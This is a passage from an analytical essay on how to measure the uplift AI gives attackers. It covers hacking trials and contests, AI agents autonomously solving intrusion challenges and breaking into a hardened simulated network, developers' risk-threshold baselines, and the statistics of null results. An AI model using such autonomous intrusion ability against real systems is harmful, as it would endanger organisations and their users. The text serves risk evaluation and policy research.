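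Refusals may also affect some users more than others. *Understanding Human-AI Collaboration in Cybersecurity Competitions* (Tang, Janis and colleagues, 2026) studied 41 people at a university hacking contest and found that 91% of the errors involving safeguards occurred in the chats of people with little experience using AI for security work. If RAND's novices had the same trouble, the safeguards reduced uplift most in the group that seemed to gain most.

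### Why speed among finishers misleads

Aguirre and colleagues also measured speed. Novices who completed a challenge did so 2.2 times as fast with AI as without it, and technical participants 1.4 times as fast. Neither difference was statistically significant. The comparison also leaves out everyone who failed, and AI can change who fails, a problem that a larger sample wouldn't fix.

Consider three people with an eight-hour limit.

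| | Without AI | With AI |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Ana | 2 hours | 1 hour |
| Ben | 4 hours | 3 hours |
| Cal | Doesn't finish | 8 hours |
| Mean among finishers | 3 hours | 4 hours |
| Median, ranking a failure as slowest | 4 hours | 3 hours |
| Mean, counting a failure as 8 hours | 4 hours 40 minutes | 4 hours |

AI helps all three, saving Ana and Ben an hour each and letting Cal finish. Yet the mean time among finishers rises from three hours to four, because it now includes Cal, who finishes slowly with AI and was left out when he failed without it. This effect grows as AI helps more people finish who would otherwise have failed.

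The bias can also exaggerate the gain in speed. If AI misled Ben so that he never finished, and did nothing for Ana or Cal, the mean time among finishers would fall from three hours to two even though nobody had become faster. In RAND's trial, more novices finished the easiest chain with AI than without it, so the 2.2-fold figure more likely understates the gain in speed than exaggerates it, but with so few finishers this is a guess.

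The measures in the last two rows of the table avoid the problem because they include Cal in both columns. The median works if at least half of each group finishes. The mean with failures counted at the time limit always works, but its value depends on the limit. The means would be 10 hours and 4 hours if the limit were 24 hours and Cal still failed without AI. Hong and colleagues used this approach for growing cells.

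Researchers can also plot the share of each group that has finished over time. After one hour, one person has finished with AI and nobody has without it. After three hours, two have finished with AI and one without, and after eight hours, three have finished with AI and two without. The AI group is never behind. Medical statisticians routinely analyze data like these with survival analysis, which records people who failed as not having finished when time ran out, rather than as missing data.

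The same problem can distort comparisons between onboarding and execution. Suppose 40 of 100 novices pass the first question without AI, and 32 of those 40 (80%) pass the second. With AI, 30 weaker novices also pass the first question. Then 34 of the original 40 and 15 of the 30 newcomers pass the second, or 49 of 70 (70%). The pass rate on the second question falls even though more people pass it and AI helps the stronger novices there too. Comparing results on later questions only among the people who reached them would therefore make uplift look more concentrated at the start than it was.

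### A contest in which teams chose their side

In a much larger contest, NeuroGrid, teams using AI were faster than human-only teams by some figures and slower by others. Hack The Box, a cybersecurity training company, held the event in November 2025, and it remains one of the largest comparisons of hackers with and without AI. The company's *Stop Hiring Like It's 2025* compares 120 teams using AI agents with 958 human-only teams on 36 challenges over 72 hours. About 73% of the AI teams solved at least one challenge, compared with 46% of the human-only teams.

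The briefing's speed figures come only from teams that solved a given challenge. By median solve time, AI teams were 43% faster, meaning they took about 30% less time. But Help Net Security's *What happens when AI teams compete against human hackers* reports that across all solving teams, the AI teams were marginally slower on average. SecurityBrief's *Agentic AI boosts elite cyber teams but hinders rookies* (2026) adds that lower-performing AI teams were 12.5% slower than comparable human teams.

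The median solve time can fall while the mean rises if AI speeds up the typical solve but also adds some very slow ones. Hack The Box attributes the weaker teams' slow times to agents getting stuck in unproductive loops. That may be right, but some of those teams may, like Cal, have been slow on challenges they would not otherwise have solved. Times from solvers alone can't distinguish between the two explanations.

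Hack The Box's headline figure was a solve rate 3.2 times as high with AI. Among teams that solved at least one challenge, however, AI teams solved 27% of the challenges and human teams 16%, a ratio of 1.7. Including teams that tried but solved nothing lowers those rates to about 20% and 7%, and raises the ratio to about 2.7. Most of the difference between 2.7 and 3.2 probably comes from how Hack The Box averaged the results. It calculated a ratio for each challenge and took the mean, so a hard challenge that 6% of AI teams and 1% of human teams solved would count as a sixfold advantage, with the same weight as an easy one that hundreds of teams solved.

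None of these ratios isolates the effect of AI, because the teams chose their own groups. 0ca (2025), in *Neurogrid CTF*, describes finishing fifth in an AI-only competition with its own prizes, only launching agents and telling them to continue when they gave up. diemoeve, in *Neurogrid CTF*, entered the separate human-only event alone and finished in the top four, so a "team" could be one person. People who can set up an autonomous hacking agent are likely to differ from people who sign up for an ordinary contest, so the AI teams might well have done better than average without AI.

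Hack The Box is more careful about another contest in a later brief, *The AI-Accelerated Cyber Team*. It found agent accounts in 17 of the top 25 teams at its 2026 event for businesses, but acknowledged that this doesn't prove the agents caused the better results. The same caution applies to NeuroGrid. Hack The Box also has a commercial interest in its main recommendation, that employers train their staff both in security and in directing AI.

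The contest is still good evidence that agents could already solve many professional-grade challenges in late 2025, since 0ca's agent captured 38 of 45 flags (hidden text that proves a break-in) without manual solving. The best AI team solved 32 of the 36 challenges, while the best human team solved them all.

### The retest

By the time RAND published its trial, people using AI for hacking had moved on from chatbots. In *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices*, Sperisen, Aguirre and colleagues (2026) returned to the same challenges with Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent. It solved each one in under an hour, for less than $20 in total.

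| | Trial | Retest |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Challenges | RAND's set | The same set |
| AI | Models from 2025, as chatbots | Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6, as agents |
| Who did the hacking | Participants, with the AI's advice | The AI, with minimal human oversight |
| Time | Up to eight hours | Under an hour per challenge |
| Comparison | Control groups without AI | None |
| Active defenders | None | None |
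| Outcome | Share of people who completed a chain | Whether the AI solved the challenge |

RAND concluded that anyone who can install Claude Code could now solve these challenges. This is an inference from what the agent did, since the result doesn't come from a group of novices using it. The inference is fairly safe because the prompts contained no meaningful hacking knowledge and the human overseers just worked around processes that had hung. A novice might take longer to notice a hung process, but that is a much smaller obstacle than carrying out the attack.

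The lack of a control group matters less than usual here. RAND's earlier participants provide a rough baseline, and almost none of them completed the harder chains in eight hours. Chance or a slightly different group of people could explain a rise of a few points, but they are unlikely to explain a change from almost never succeeding to succeeding every time. The retest doesn't show how much the agent helps a skilled attacker, who might have solved the challenges without it.

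The speed and cost figures deserve more caution. Sperisen and colleagues saw one model use progress that a different model had already made on a target, which made at least one attack faster and cheaper than it would have been from a clean start. Real attackers could benefit in the same way, because an organisation that only partly cleans up after a break-in may leave a shortcut for the next attacker's agent.

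### Newer models or a different way of using them?

RAND changed both the models and how it used them, so the retest alone can't show which change mattered more. Tang and colleagues' contest helps separate the two effects, because their participants and agents had access to the same three Claude models and faced the same 17 newly written challenges.

The best agent scored 4,900 of 7,700 points, enough for second place among the human teams, and cost about $95. Claude Opus 4.1, one of the chatbots in RAND's trial, scored 4,300 in the same agent software, which would have put it fifth. So a model that gave RAND's participants little clear uplift as a chatbot was already a strong competitor as an agent. The hacking group that Anthropic calls GTG-1002 was already using an agent, Claude Code, in the month that RAND's trial began.

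Judging by the chat logs, people seem to have done worse because they were in effect relaying messages between the model and the computer, which an agent does instantly. They mostly pasted in a whole challenge and asked the AI to solve it. When it suggested a command, they typically ran it and sent back the output within 23 seconds, and they rejected fewer than 1% of its suggestions. People with more experience of using AI gave it better context and succeeded in 62% of their tasks, compared with 27% for the less experienced.

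But the model also mattered a lot. The agent that had scored 4,900 points scored only 1,100 with Claude Haiku 3.5, an older and weaker model. The software around a model can also cancel out the model's advantages. Zou, Fredrikson and colleagues compared agents with ten security professionals on a university network of about 8,000 machines. Their system, ARTEMIS, beat nine of the ten, while existing agents such as Codex did worse than most of the professionals.

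Tang and colleagues did not assign anyone at random, and their agents had up to three attempts at each challenge. But they handled failure sensibly when they compared speed, counting an agent's full time budget for every challenge it failed. By this count, the best agent needed about four hours. The contest lasted 24 hours, but people presumably spent some of that time eating and sleeping.

The newest models in the trial came out in August 2025 and those in the retest in February 2026. According to Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections*, AISI estimated in February 2026 that the length of hacking task that leading models could complete 80% of the time had been doubling every 4.7 months. AISI measures length by how long a human expert would need. At that rate, the length would grow about 2.4 times in six months. That is enough for models to complete a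 challenge that had been slightly too long for them, but not obviously enough to explain the whole change.

Agents also do more work per attempt. AISI's *Measuring AI Agents' Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios* tested seven models on simulated attacks and found that each doubling of computing power added about the same amount of progress, with no plateau. Someone typing questions into a chatbot for eight hours is unlikely to use as much computing power as an agent that runs continuously.

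Agents probably explain much of the difference, and newer models a good part of the rest. Researchers could find out by having novices attempt the same challenges with the old and new models, each as a chatbot and as an agent. If the old models also solved the harder chains when run as agents, RAND's trial would have underestimated what was possible at the time, as well as what was about to become possible.

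### Targets that don't fight back

RAND's challenges have a known solution and a target that doesn't respond to the attacker. Solving them shows that someone has access to a capability, which is one of the things a successful attack requires. Defenders of a real target may notice the intruder, cut off access or change passwords during the attack. AISI made a similar point about its own tests of Claude Mythos Preview, which did not penalize the model for actions that would have set off security alerts. Sperisen and colleagues also note that defenders are gaining from AI, and that tests of attack alone leave this out. They call for tests with active defenders.

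Real systems can also be harder because nobody has said where to look. SC Media describes an agent that searched for an hour, taking about 500 actions, without finding the cause of suspicious activity on a company's server. A human analyst found an exposed login page with a default password in about five minutes.

Some of these objections no longer apply to later models. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) describes a simulated company network with strong security and no deliberately planted way in. Both models broke into it in every completed run, without human help and with their safeguards off, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time. Zorz (2026), in *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range*, reports a median of 15.4 hours and $168 for GPT-6.2 Astra, and 42.6 hours and $429 for GPT-6 Astra. Because GPT-5.6 Sol has no time per success, a ranking by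 speed would leave out the model that did worst.

The network had automated protection but no human or AI defenders to respond to an intrusion. A misconfiguration also gave the models a better starting position than AISI had intended. Like RAND's retest, this test measured what AI can do rather than how much it would help a human attacker. The lack of defenders is realistic for an organisation with nobody watching its network, and 15 hours is fast in that case. A company with a good security team would have those 15 hours to notice the attack and stop it.

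## Which comparison makes a claim of little uplift credible?

RAND's retest didn't need a control group because the change was so large. When the change is smaller, whether AI seems to help at all can depend on the baseline.

Suppose 20% of would-be attackers complete some attack with a newly released model. The success rates in this table are invented.

| Baseline | Success rate | Risk ratio for the new model | Question it answers |
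| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Internet without AI | 5% | 4 | What does the model add for someone who has no other AI? |
| Tools available in 2021 | 4% | 5 | How much easier is the attack than it was in 2021? |
| The developer's previous model | 16% | 1.25 | What did the latest upgrade add? |
| The best rival or open-weight model | 10% | 2 | What does this release add to what attackers can already get? |
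| Hired human help | 25% | 0.8 | Would the attackers do better to pay someone? |
| The same attackers before they adopted AI | 8% | 2.5 | How much have these attackers improved? |

All six ratios could be correct, and a company that wanted to reassure people could pick the 1.25 or the 0.8.

The comparison with hired help is only fair if the attackers could hire someone. Fraudsters can easily find writers and programmers, so for them AI mostly changes the price. Someone planning a biological attack would need a specialist willing to help with mass murder, and anyone they asked might go to the police. AI that does the job slightly worse than the specialist has a ratio below 1, but it still greatly helps attackers who could never have recruited one.

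Comparing attackers with their own past removes differences between groups, but not the effects of time. If a gang breaks into four companies a month before it adopts AI and ten a month afterwards, its output has risen 2.5-fold. If similar gangs without AI went from four to six over the same period, the increase due to AI is closer to 1.7-fold (ten divided by six). Even that may be too high, because a gang that is already expanding may be more likely to adopt AI. This correction also requires gangs that don't use AI, and Google's researchers now assume that every attacker uses it.

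### Public information can be hard to use

OpenAI tests whether hackers could have found the same help in public sources. This uses the internet as the baseline but leaves out the work of finding and applying what is there. If a task requires 30 facts, all of them published, a novice who gets each one right 90% of the time has about a 4% chance of getting them all right. If AI raises the 90% to 98%, the chance of getting all 30 is about 55%, even though the AI supplied only public information.

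For example, Firefox's code is public, so a skilled reader can sometimes spot a security fix and work out the flaw behind it before users receive the update. According to *Open-weight models*, a page where the research group Epoch AI tracks models that anyone can download, one of these models, GLM 5.3, turned published fixes into working exploits for six Firefox releases. Each exploit cost roughly $1,000 and needed only one click from the victim. A working exploit is much more useful to an attacker than the published fix alone.

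OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), which sets out how the company handles the most severe risks, contains a more demanding test. One condition for tracking a danger is that it be "net new", meaning that nobody could bring it about with existing tools "at that scale, by that threat actor, or for that cost". Applying this test to the phishing operators that OpenAI banned would have required an estimate of what their campaign cost with and without ChatGPT, which the question about public sources did not require.

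### Small steps add up

Comparing each model with the one before it can hide a large change. Suppose a developer releases four models after its original one, each makes attackers 1.3 times as successful as the one before, and the best open-weight model is always two releases behind.

| Release | Compared with the original model | Compared with the previous release | Compared with the best open-weight model |
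| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| First | 1.3 | 1.3 | n/a |
| Second | 1.69 | 1.3 | 1.69 |
| Third | 2.20 | 1.3 | 1.69 |
| Fourth | 2.86 | 1.3 | 1.69 |

By the fourth release, attackers succeed about 2.9 times as often as they did with the original model, even though the developer can truthfully say that each release adds only 30% over the previous one. A developer that tightens safeguards only when a single release adds 50% or more will never tighten them, while one that does so when attackers succeed twice as often as with the original model will act at the third release. Comparing each release with open-weight models also hides the growth, because both sides of the comparison are improving at the same rate.

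(A success rate can't grow like this forever, since a rate of 40% has no room to rise 2.9-fold. The number of attacks can.)

The previous model or an open-weight model can still be the right baseline. If attackers will have the older models whatever the developer decides, holding back the fourth release prevents only the last 30% increase. A developer deciding whether to release one model should therefore use the 1.3 or 1.69 figure. A government deciding how much to spend on defence should use the 2.9 figure, because defenders face the whole increase.

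A developer's own previous model is a weaker basis for claiming little uplift than an open-weight model, because the developer can still withdraw its own model or add safeguards to it. Nobody can recall an open-weight model once thousands of people have downloaded it.

### The argument over marginal risk

Researchers call the amount that one model adds to existing danger its marginal risk. Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues made the best-known case for measuring it in *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (2024), during a dispute over whether developers should publish powerful models openly. Their complaint was that warnings about open models often left out the comparison with closed models or with existing technology such as web search. They wanted anyone making such a warning to work through six steps:

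1. Identify the threat.
2. Estimate the risk that exists without open models.
3. Describe the defences that already exist.
4. Give evidence of what open models add.
5. Consider how easily people could defend against the addition.
6. State the remaining uncertainties and assumptions.

They applied this to several kinds of misuse, including hacking and biological weapons, and concluded that existing research was insufficient to characterise the marginal risk. They were criticising the evidence, so they didn't establish that the marginal risk was low. Models were also far weaker then. Their demand for a comparison has lasted, and it is hard to object to.

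The objections concern what happens when every developer reasons this way. Imagine that attackers succeed 10 times a year without AI and 20 times if at least one capable model is available. Five companies each plan to release one. Each company argues that its own model will add no successful attacks because the other four companies will release theirs anyway. All five are right, but together their releases double the number of successful attacks.

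Under its earlier policy, Anthropic avoided this problem by committing to reduce the absolute risk from its own models to an acceptable level, whether or not its rivals did the same. It dropped that commitment in February 2026. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) argues that if careful developers pause while others carry on, the developers with the weakest protections will set the pace, and the world could end up less safe.

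That argument is reasonable, but it assumes the careful developer has little effect on the others. Anthropic defines marginal risk analysis in terms of the risks "unavoidably posed by other AI systems". If a release pushes rivals to hurry, or gives them answers to train their own models on, some of the risk from their systems was avoidable.

### What the developers compare with

OpenAI, Google and Anthropic each set at least some of their danger thresholds relative to a baseline of the world at an earlier time or without AI. When deciding how to handle a dangerous model, they also allow themselves to consider what rivals have released.

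A model reaches OpenAI's "High" threshold for biological and chemical weapons if it gives novices meaningful help in creating known threats "relative to unlimited access to baseline of tools available in 2021". This avoids the accumulation problem because the baseline stays fixed as new models come out. The baseline still includes some AI, since GPT-3 was already available in 2021. The comparison also counts improvements unrelated to AI as uplift. If laboratory suppliers' websites have become much easier to use since 2021, a novice with today's websites and AI will outperform one with 2021 tools by more than the AI contributed.

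OpenAI's "High" threshold for hacking covers models that remove "existing bottlenecks" to scaling up attacks, but it doesn't specify what date "existing" refers to. The "Critical" threshold covers, among other things, models that can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without human help. This criterion needs no baseline because it describes what the AI can do by itself, but it also doesn't measure how much any attacker gains.

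The wording dates from April 2025. In August 2026, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* said that the company would evolve the framework. OpenAI was still applying the framework two weeks later, when *Path to Astra* announced that Astra was the company's first model to reach the Critical threshold for hacking.

Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) frames its misuse thresholds in terms of additional expected harm "relative to a baseline without generative AI". Unlike OpenAI's 2021 baseline, this baseline leaves other technology as it is today, so in principle it isolates what AI adds. But it is getting harder to observe, because fewer people now live without generative AI.

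Google changes the comparison after a model crosses a threshold. When judging whether the remaining risk is acceptable, it may consider how capable other public models are and how well they are protected. If they are similarly capable and have few protections, Google reasons, its own release probably adds little risk. This follows the distinction between total risk and the risk from one release quite closely. A model could therefore provide a great deal of uplift by the first comparison and still be acceptable to release by the second.

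Anthropic has two biological and chemical thresholds, and only the one for new weapons has a baseline. The test is whether a model could replace scarce specialists, and a footnote suggests comparing this with a world that has only the best AI models of 2023. The baseline therefore combines hired human help with AI fixed at its 2023 level, including whatever help GPT-4 could give. For known weapons, Anthropic doesn't specify what "significantly help" is compared with. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* criticises this kind of ambiguity, noting that many thresholds don't specify whether people in the baseline already have AI.

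In February 2025, Meta's Frontier AI Framework, which OpenAI credits as a partial source for its own criteria, reserved its highest risk level for a model that would "uniquely" enable a catastrophic scenario. Taken literally, that is a very weak test, because if two companies released models that each enabled the same attack, neither model would uniquely enable it and neither would reach the highest risk level.

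OpenAI and Anthropic limit how far they can rely on their rivals' behaviour. OpenAI may relax its safeguards if another developer releases a dangerous model without comparable ones, but only if it judges that this won't meaningfully increase the overall risk. It must also announce the change and stay more protective than the other developer. If every company followed that last rule, they couldn't keep weakening their safeguards in response to each other. But a single company that didn't follow it could still lead all the others to weaken theirs.

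If Anthropic considers industry-wide risk high and defends its decision to proceed partly by pointing to other developers, its rules require it to publish how its models and protections compare with competitors', how the comparison affected its decision, and what it did to warn the public. If the comparison plays a major role, Anthropic's board and its Long-Term Benefit Trust, an oversight body, must both approve the risk report. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* points out that these reports let the company signal that industry-wide risk is unacceptably high even while it proceeds.

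### The alternative keeps improving

A claim that a model adds little to what attackers can already download goes out of date quickly. In October 2026, Epoch AI estimated that open-weight models trailed closed ones in hacking by six to seven months. It puts the average gap in general ability since January at four months. So an unchanged model that is far ahead of anything downloadable in January may have no advantage by August.

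The gap between open-weight and closed models depends on the test. AISI examined GLM-5.2, released in June 2026, which was the most capable open-weight model for hacking that it had tested. On short, narrow tasks, GLM-5.2 performed about as well as Claude Opus 4.6, released four months earlier in February. On long simulated attacks, it matched only Claude Opus 4.5, released seven months before GLM-5.2 in November 2025. The long attacks are more like real ones, so the seven-month gap is probably the better guide to how much capability hackers lack. Earlier open-weight models had trailed by six to ten months in AISI's internal tests.

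By the month RAND published its retest, people could download GLM-5.2, which was about as good at short hacking tasks as Opus 4.6, the model RAND had used. No company could read their prompts or ban them. Nobody has shown that GLM-5.2 would solve RAND's challenges, but it would be unwise to assume that it couldn't.

The marginal risk of a release depends on both how long the model stays ahead of open-weight models and how much harm it adds during that time, so a short lead doesn't guarantee a small risk. Suppose an unprotected new model would allow ten more successful attacks a month than the best open-weight model does. If that advantage stays constant for six months and then disappears, the release causes 60 extra attacks. If it shrinks steadily to zero over the six months, the release causes about 30. A company that describes either as a temporary increase should also give the number.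 Defenders can use those months too, for instance to fix flaws before attackers have an equally good model.

### Control groups that use AI anyway

An experiment's control group provides a no-AI baseline only if its members don't use AI. Suppose 40% of people succeed at a task with AI and 20% without it. If 30% of the control group secretly uses AI and benefits just as much, the control group's success rate rises to 26%. The risk ratio then falls from 2 to about 1.5, and the difference in success rates falls from 20 percentage points to 14. If half the control group uses AI, the risk ratio falls to 1.33.

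Researchers can correct for this if they know how many people used AI. In the first case, everyone in the AI group used it and 30% of the control group did, a difference of 70 percentage points. Dividing the 14-point gap by 0.7 recovers the original 20 points. This only works if people admit to using AI. Excluding the rule-breakers is less reliable, because they may be more resourceful than the others or having more trouble with the task.

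Hong and colleagues' biology trial avoided most of the problem by blocking AI tools on the control group's devices. Blocking access is easier in a supervised laboratory than in a study where people work at home for weeks. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* recommends monitoring whether participants follow the rules and keeping the same version of the model throughout. It also recommends randomising in a way that accounts for how participants might influence each other. For example, if classmates are likely to share answers, researchers can assign whole classes to one group or the other.

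An "internet-only" control group may be using a weaker AI even if researchers block chatbots, because Google has put AI-written answers above many of its search results since 2024. Researchers can remove those answers, but they can't easily remove every page that someone wrote with AI. If such pages raised the control group's success rate from 5% to 10%, and 20% still succeeded with the new model, the risk ratio would fall from 4 to 2. A reader might conclude that AI had become less dangerous, even though it had helped more people succeed without a chatbot.

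An ordinary search engine is still a sensible baseline for measuring what a chatbot adds for people today, but it doesn't show how much AI has added altogether. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, which explains how the company meets its legal obligations, mixes the two questions. It places a model in the lowest tier for biological and chemical weapons if the model offers minimal advantage over public information or search engines, and in the middle tier if it gives novices meaningful help compared with the tools of 2021. As search engines improve, the same model could fit both descriptions.

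Readers can spot such problems only if developers describe their baselines. *STREAM (ChemBio)* asks developers who compare a model with people to report who those people were, how they were recruited, how well they did, and how their test differed from the model's. Developers should also explain how they motivated participants, since bored or rushed volunteers make a weak baseline. A developer with no human baseline should explain why and offer another comparison.

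STREAM's main checklist is for tests of the AI alone, though an appendix gives preliminary guidance on uplift studies. It would help if uplift studies also reported whether the control group's search engine included AI and how many of its members used AI anyway. STREAM also warns that companies have sometimes made their models look better by comparing them with rivals' outdated scores. A company that wants to report little uplift is instead tempted to compare its model with the strongest alternative it can find.

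### A $6.3 billion theft with no baseline

In late October 2026, hackers stole about $6.3 billion from the cryptocurrency exchange Binance. The Record's *FBI blames N. Korea's TraderTraitor for Binance theft* (2026) names the suspected group. Futurism's account of Binance's investigation describes months of preparation, including sham job interviews and the hijacking of an AI tool. Neither the size of the loss nor the involvement of an AI tool proves that AI gives hackers enormous uplift.

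The security executive Ori Segal disagreed in The Jerusalem Post's *Binance hack exposed risk from its own AI tools, expert says* (2026). He argued that the only new element was the hijacked AI tool, which belonged to Binance, and that the other steps needed no AI.

If Segal is right, the theft is poor evidence about how much chatbots help hackers, and stricter safeguards on the hackers' own AI might not have prevented it. It could still involve uplift in the broad sense, because AI that a victim installs can also increase the harm. The amount of uplift depends on what the hackers could have done without that AI. The victim's AI tool added almost nothing if they could have reached the same money through an ordinary administrator's account, but it accounts for nearly all of the $6.3 billion if it was their only way in.

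The FBI blamed the same hackers for stealing about $1.5 billion from another exchange, Bybit, in February 2025. The two losses differ by a factor of about four, but that doesn't show how much AI contributed, because the size of a theft depends heavily on how much money the victim was holding. To estimate AI's contribution, investigators would have to work out what other routes to Binance's money the hackers had and how likely those were to work.

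## When does a finding of no difference support the claim?

Even with a well-chosen baseline, a study may find no clear difference between people with AI and people without it. That can mean that AI adds little, or that the study was too small to tell.

Suppose 5 of 100 people complete a task without AI and 8 of 100 complete it with AI, a risk ratio of 1.6. If AI made no difference, chance alone would produce a gap at least this large about 40% of the time, so the result is far from statistically significant at the usual 5% cutoff. But the approximate 95% confidence interval runs from 0.54 to 4.7, so the data are consistent with AI nearly halving people's chances of success or quadrupling them.

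The interval comes from the logarithm of the ratio, which has a standard error (the typical size of its chance variation) of:

√(1/5 − 1/100 + 1/8 − 1/100) ≈ 0.55

Going 1.96 standard errors either side of ln 1.6 and undoing the logarithm gives a range of 0.54 to 4.7. The terms 1/5 and 1/8 are by far the largest in the sum, so precision depends much more on the number of successes than on the number of volunteers. A study with 1,000 people per group and the same 5 and 8 successes would not estimate the ratio any more precisely.

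Researchers often mistake a non-significant finding for evidence of no effect. *Nonsignificance misinterpreted as an effect's absence in psychology* (Murphy, Merz and colleagues, 2025) examined 599 articles that discussed a non-significant finding. It estimates that 76 to 85% of such articles made this mistake, and that only 4 to 8% raised the possibility that the study had missed a real effect. The criterion was strict and counted phrases like "the groups were similar" as errors. But none of the articles stated how small an effect would have to be before it stopped mattering, and without that a reader can't tell whether a study has ruled out an effect large enough to matter.

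### Would the study have noticed?

If AI doubled the success rate from 5% to 10%, a trial with 100 people per group would have only about a 25% chance of detecting the difference. Hong and colleagues' biology trial also had low statistical power, with about a 36% chance of detecting an odds ratio of 2.

Power is useful for planning a study, but once the results are in, the confidence interval is a better guide to what the study has ruled out. The same trial would have about 90% power to detect a rise from 5% to 20%, yet 5 successes without AI and 8 with it don't exclude a fourfold rise. The planners assumed that 5% of people would succeed unaided, but the true rate might be 3%, with AI raising it to 12%.

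Many uplift studies are small. The 16 that Paskov and colleagues discussed with their interviewees had a median of 110 participants, or 55 per group if there were two equal groups. Vaccaro and colleagues' table lists nine earlier evaluations, and for four of them it gives no uplift ratio, only a note that the result was not significant. Two of those four had ten or fewer people in each condition. With ten people per group, a study that compares scores has 80% power only if AI raises the average score by about 1.3 standard deviations, enough for a typical AI user to beat about 90% of the control group.

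### Testing for a small effect

No statistical test can show that an effect is exactly zero, but researchers can use equivalence testing to check whether it is smaller than some limit. Lakens (2017), in *Equivalence Tests*, recommends basing the limit on the smallest effect that would matter in practice. Researchers then test the assumption that the true effect is at least that large. If the data contradict this assumption, researchers can conclude that any effect is probably too small to matter.

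The standard version runs this test in both directions, but only the upper limit matters for a claim of little uplift, because an AI that makes attackers less effective does not increase the danger.

Significance and equivalence are separate questions, so a study can give any combination of answers. Here the limit is a doubling.

| Successes without AI | Successes with AI | Risk ratio (95% interval) | Significant difference? | Rules out a doubling? |
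| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 5 of 100 | 8 of 100 | 1.6 (0.54 to 4.7) | No | No |
| 5 of 100 | 20 of 100 | 4.0 (1.6 to 10) | Yes | No |
| 16 of 320 | 16 of 320 | 1.0 (0.51 to 1.97) | No | Yes |
| 1,000 of 20,000 | 1,100 of 20,000 | 1.1 (1.01 to 1.20) | Yes | Yes |

The first and third studies would both report "no significant difference", but only the third supports a claim of little uplift. The fourth supports it too, even though it found a significant effect.

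Conventions differ on which interval to use. *Beyond "Non-Significant" Results* (Tomek, Caldwell and Eisner, 2026) explains that an equivalence test at the usual 5% level corresponds to a 90% interval, which is narrower than a 95% one. In the first study, the 90% interval ends at 3.97, so a company could say it had ruled out a fourfold rise, while a critic using the 95% interval could say it hadn't. Both intervals are rough because there were so few successes. The company should choose the interval and the limit before it sees the data.

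### Three hundred people per group

Suppose AI truly makes no difference, 5% of people succeed either way, and the observed rates happen to come out equal. Ruling out a doubling then takes roughly 300 people per group. The upper end of the 95% interval has to fall below 2, which means:

1.96 × √(2 × (1/(0.05n) − 1/n)) < ln 2

This gives n ≈ 304, with about 15 successes in each group.

Even 304 people per group is optimistic, because observed rates rarely come out exactly equal. About half the time, the AI users will do slightly better by luck, and the interval will then extend past 2. A study needs about 620 people per group for an 80% chance of ruling out a doubling, and about 1,800 for the same chance of ruling out a 50% rise.

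These numbers are why so few studies can support a claim of little relative uplift. They are also a reason to choose a task that more people can finish. If 30% of people succeed unaided and the observed success rates in the two groups are equal, about 40 people per group are enough to rule out a doubling. But an easier task may be a worse stand-in for an attack.

### Who decides what is small enough?

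In medicine, researchers can ask patients how large a change they notice. *Making 'null effects' informative* gives the example of back pain on a 100-millimetre scale, where patients say they feel "slightly better" rather than the same once the change reaches 9 millimetres. When drug regulators compare how the body absorbs two versions of a drug, they use a fixed rule that the 90% interval for the ratio must lie between 0.80 and 1.25. Applying that rule to a task with a 5% success rate would require over 2,000 people per group.

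Uplift researchers have no patients to ask how large a difference matters, and no agreed rule for deciding. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest, as an example, planning studies around a fivefold increase. That seems much too lenient as a limit for claiming little uplift, since a model that quadrupled attackers' success rate would fall below it.

The expected-harm model is a better starting point. Suppose 100 attackers try each year, 5% succeed, and a government could accept at most two additional successes. The limit is then a success rate of 7%, or a risk ratio of 1.4. If 1,000 attackers try, the same two additional successes would raise the rate from 5% to only 5.2%. A trial would need about 95,000 people per group to rule out an increase that small, so the government would need another kind of evidence.

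Researchers also disagree about whether to guard more against false positives or missed effects. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation*, a 2026 set of 33 guidelines, recommends that new claims about AI's effects rest on results that chance would produce less than 0.5% of the time, instead of the usual 5%, on the grounds that false positives in a young field set bad precedents. Vaccaro and colleagues argue that in misuse studies, missing a dangerous model is worse than a false alarm. They recommend 95% power at the usual 5% cutoff and lenient corrections for testing many outcomes, with the uncorrected results published as well.

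The stricter cutoff makes a study more likely to miss a real effect. With 30 people per group and a true effect of 0.4 standard deviations, a study has about a one-in-three chance of passing the 5% cutoff and only about a one-in-ten chance of passing the 0.5% cutoff. Accepting more misses is a reasonable way to avoid false claims that AI helps, provided nobody treats a failure to pass as evidence that AI doesn't help. An equivalence test avoids this mistake by requiring whoever claims little uplift to supply the evidence. Both papers recommend equivalence tests for results of this kind.

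The Amazon study shows why the direction of the test matters. Gupta and colleagues confirmed material uplift only if a measure of plan quality rose by at least a tenth of its scale and the rise was statistically significant after a strict correction. Both conditions had to hold for people who planned with the model from the start and for people who used it to revise a plan. They rightly set this rule in advance, but a model can help without meeting such a demanding rule. In the chemical domain, people who revised their plans with the model improved on the operational side, but the study still classified the domain as having no material uplift.

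### One main outcome, and several steps

A company that chooses its outcome variable after seeing the results can usually report "no significant difference". If AI helps attackers and a study has 50% power on each of three independent outcomes, there is an 88% chance that at least one is non-significant.

The guidelines therefore ask researchers to name one main outcome, and the size of effect that would matter, before the study begins. If they change the outcome later, they should report both analyses. For claims about attackers, the natural choice is a defined end goal, such as a working intrusion on a practice network, because it is hard to reinterpret and close to the harm.

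A single end goal can miss partial help, though, such as the AI group's lead on most steps of the biology trial. Researchers can detect partial help by also recording the furthest step each person reaches, which gives one ordered measure rather than a dozen to pick from. If they choose the steps in advance and report all of them, readers can see this help without mistaking it for success.

Someone who claims little uplift on several outcomes should have to show it on each one. This removes the temptation to add outcomes until one supports the claim, because each added outcome makes the claim harder to establish.

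### Watching how people use the AI

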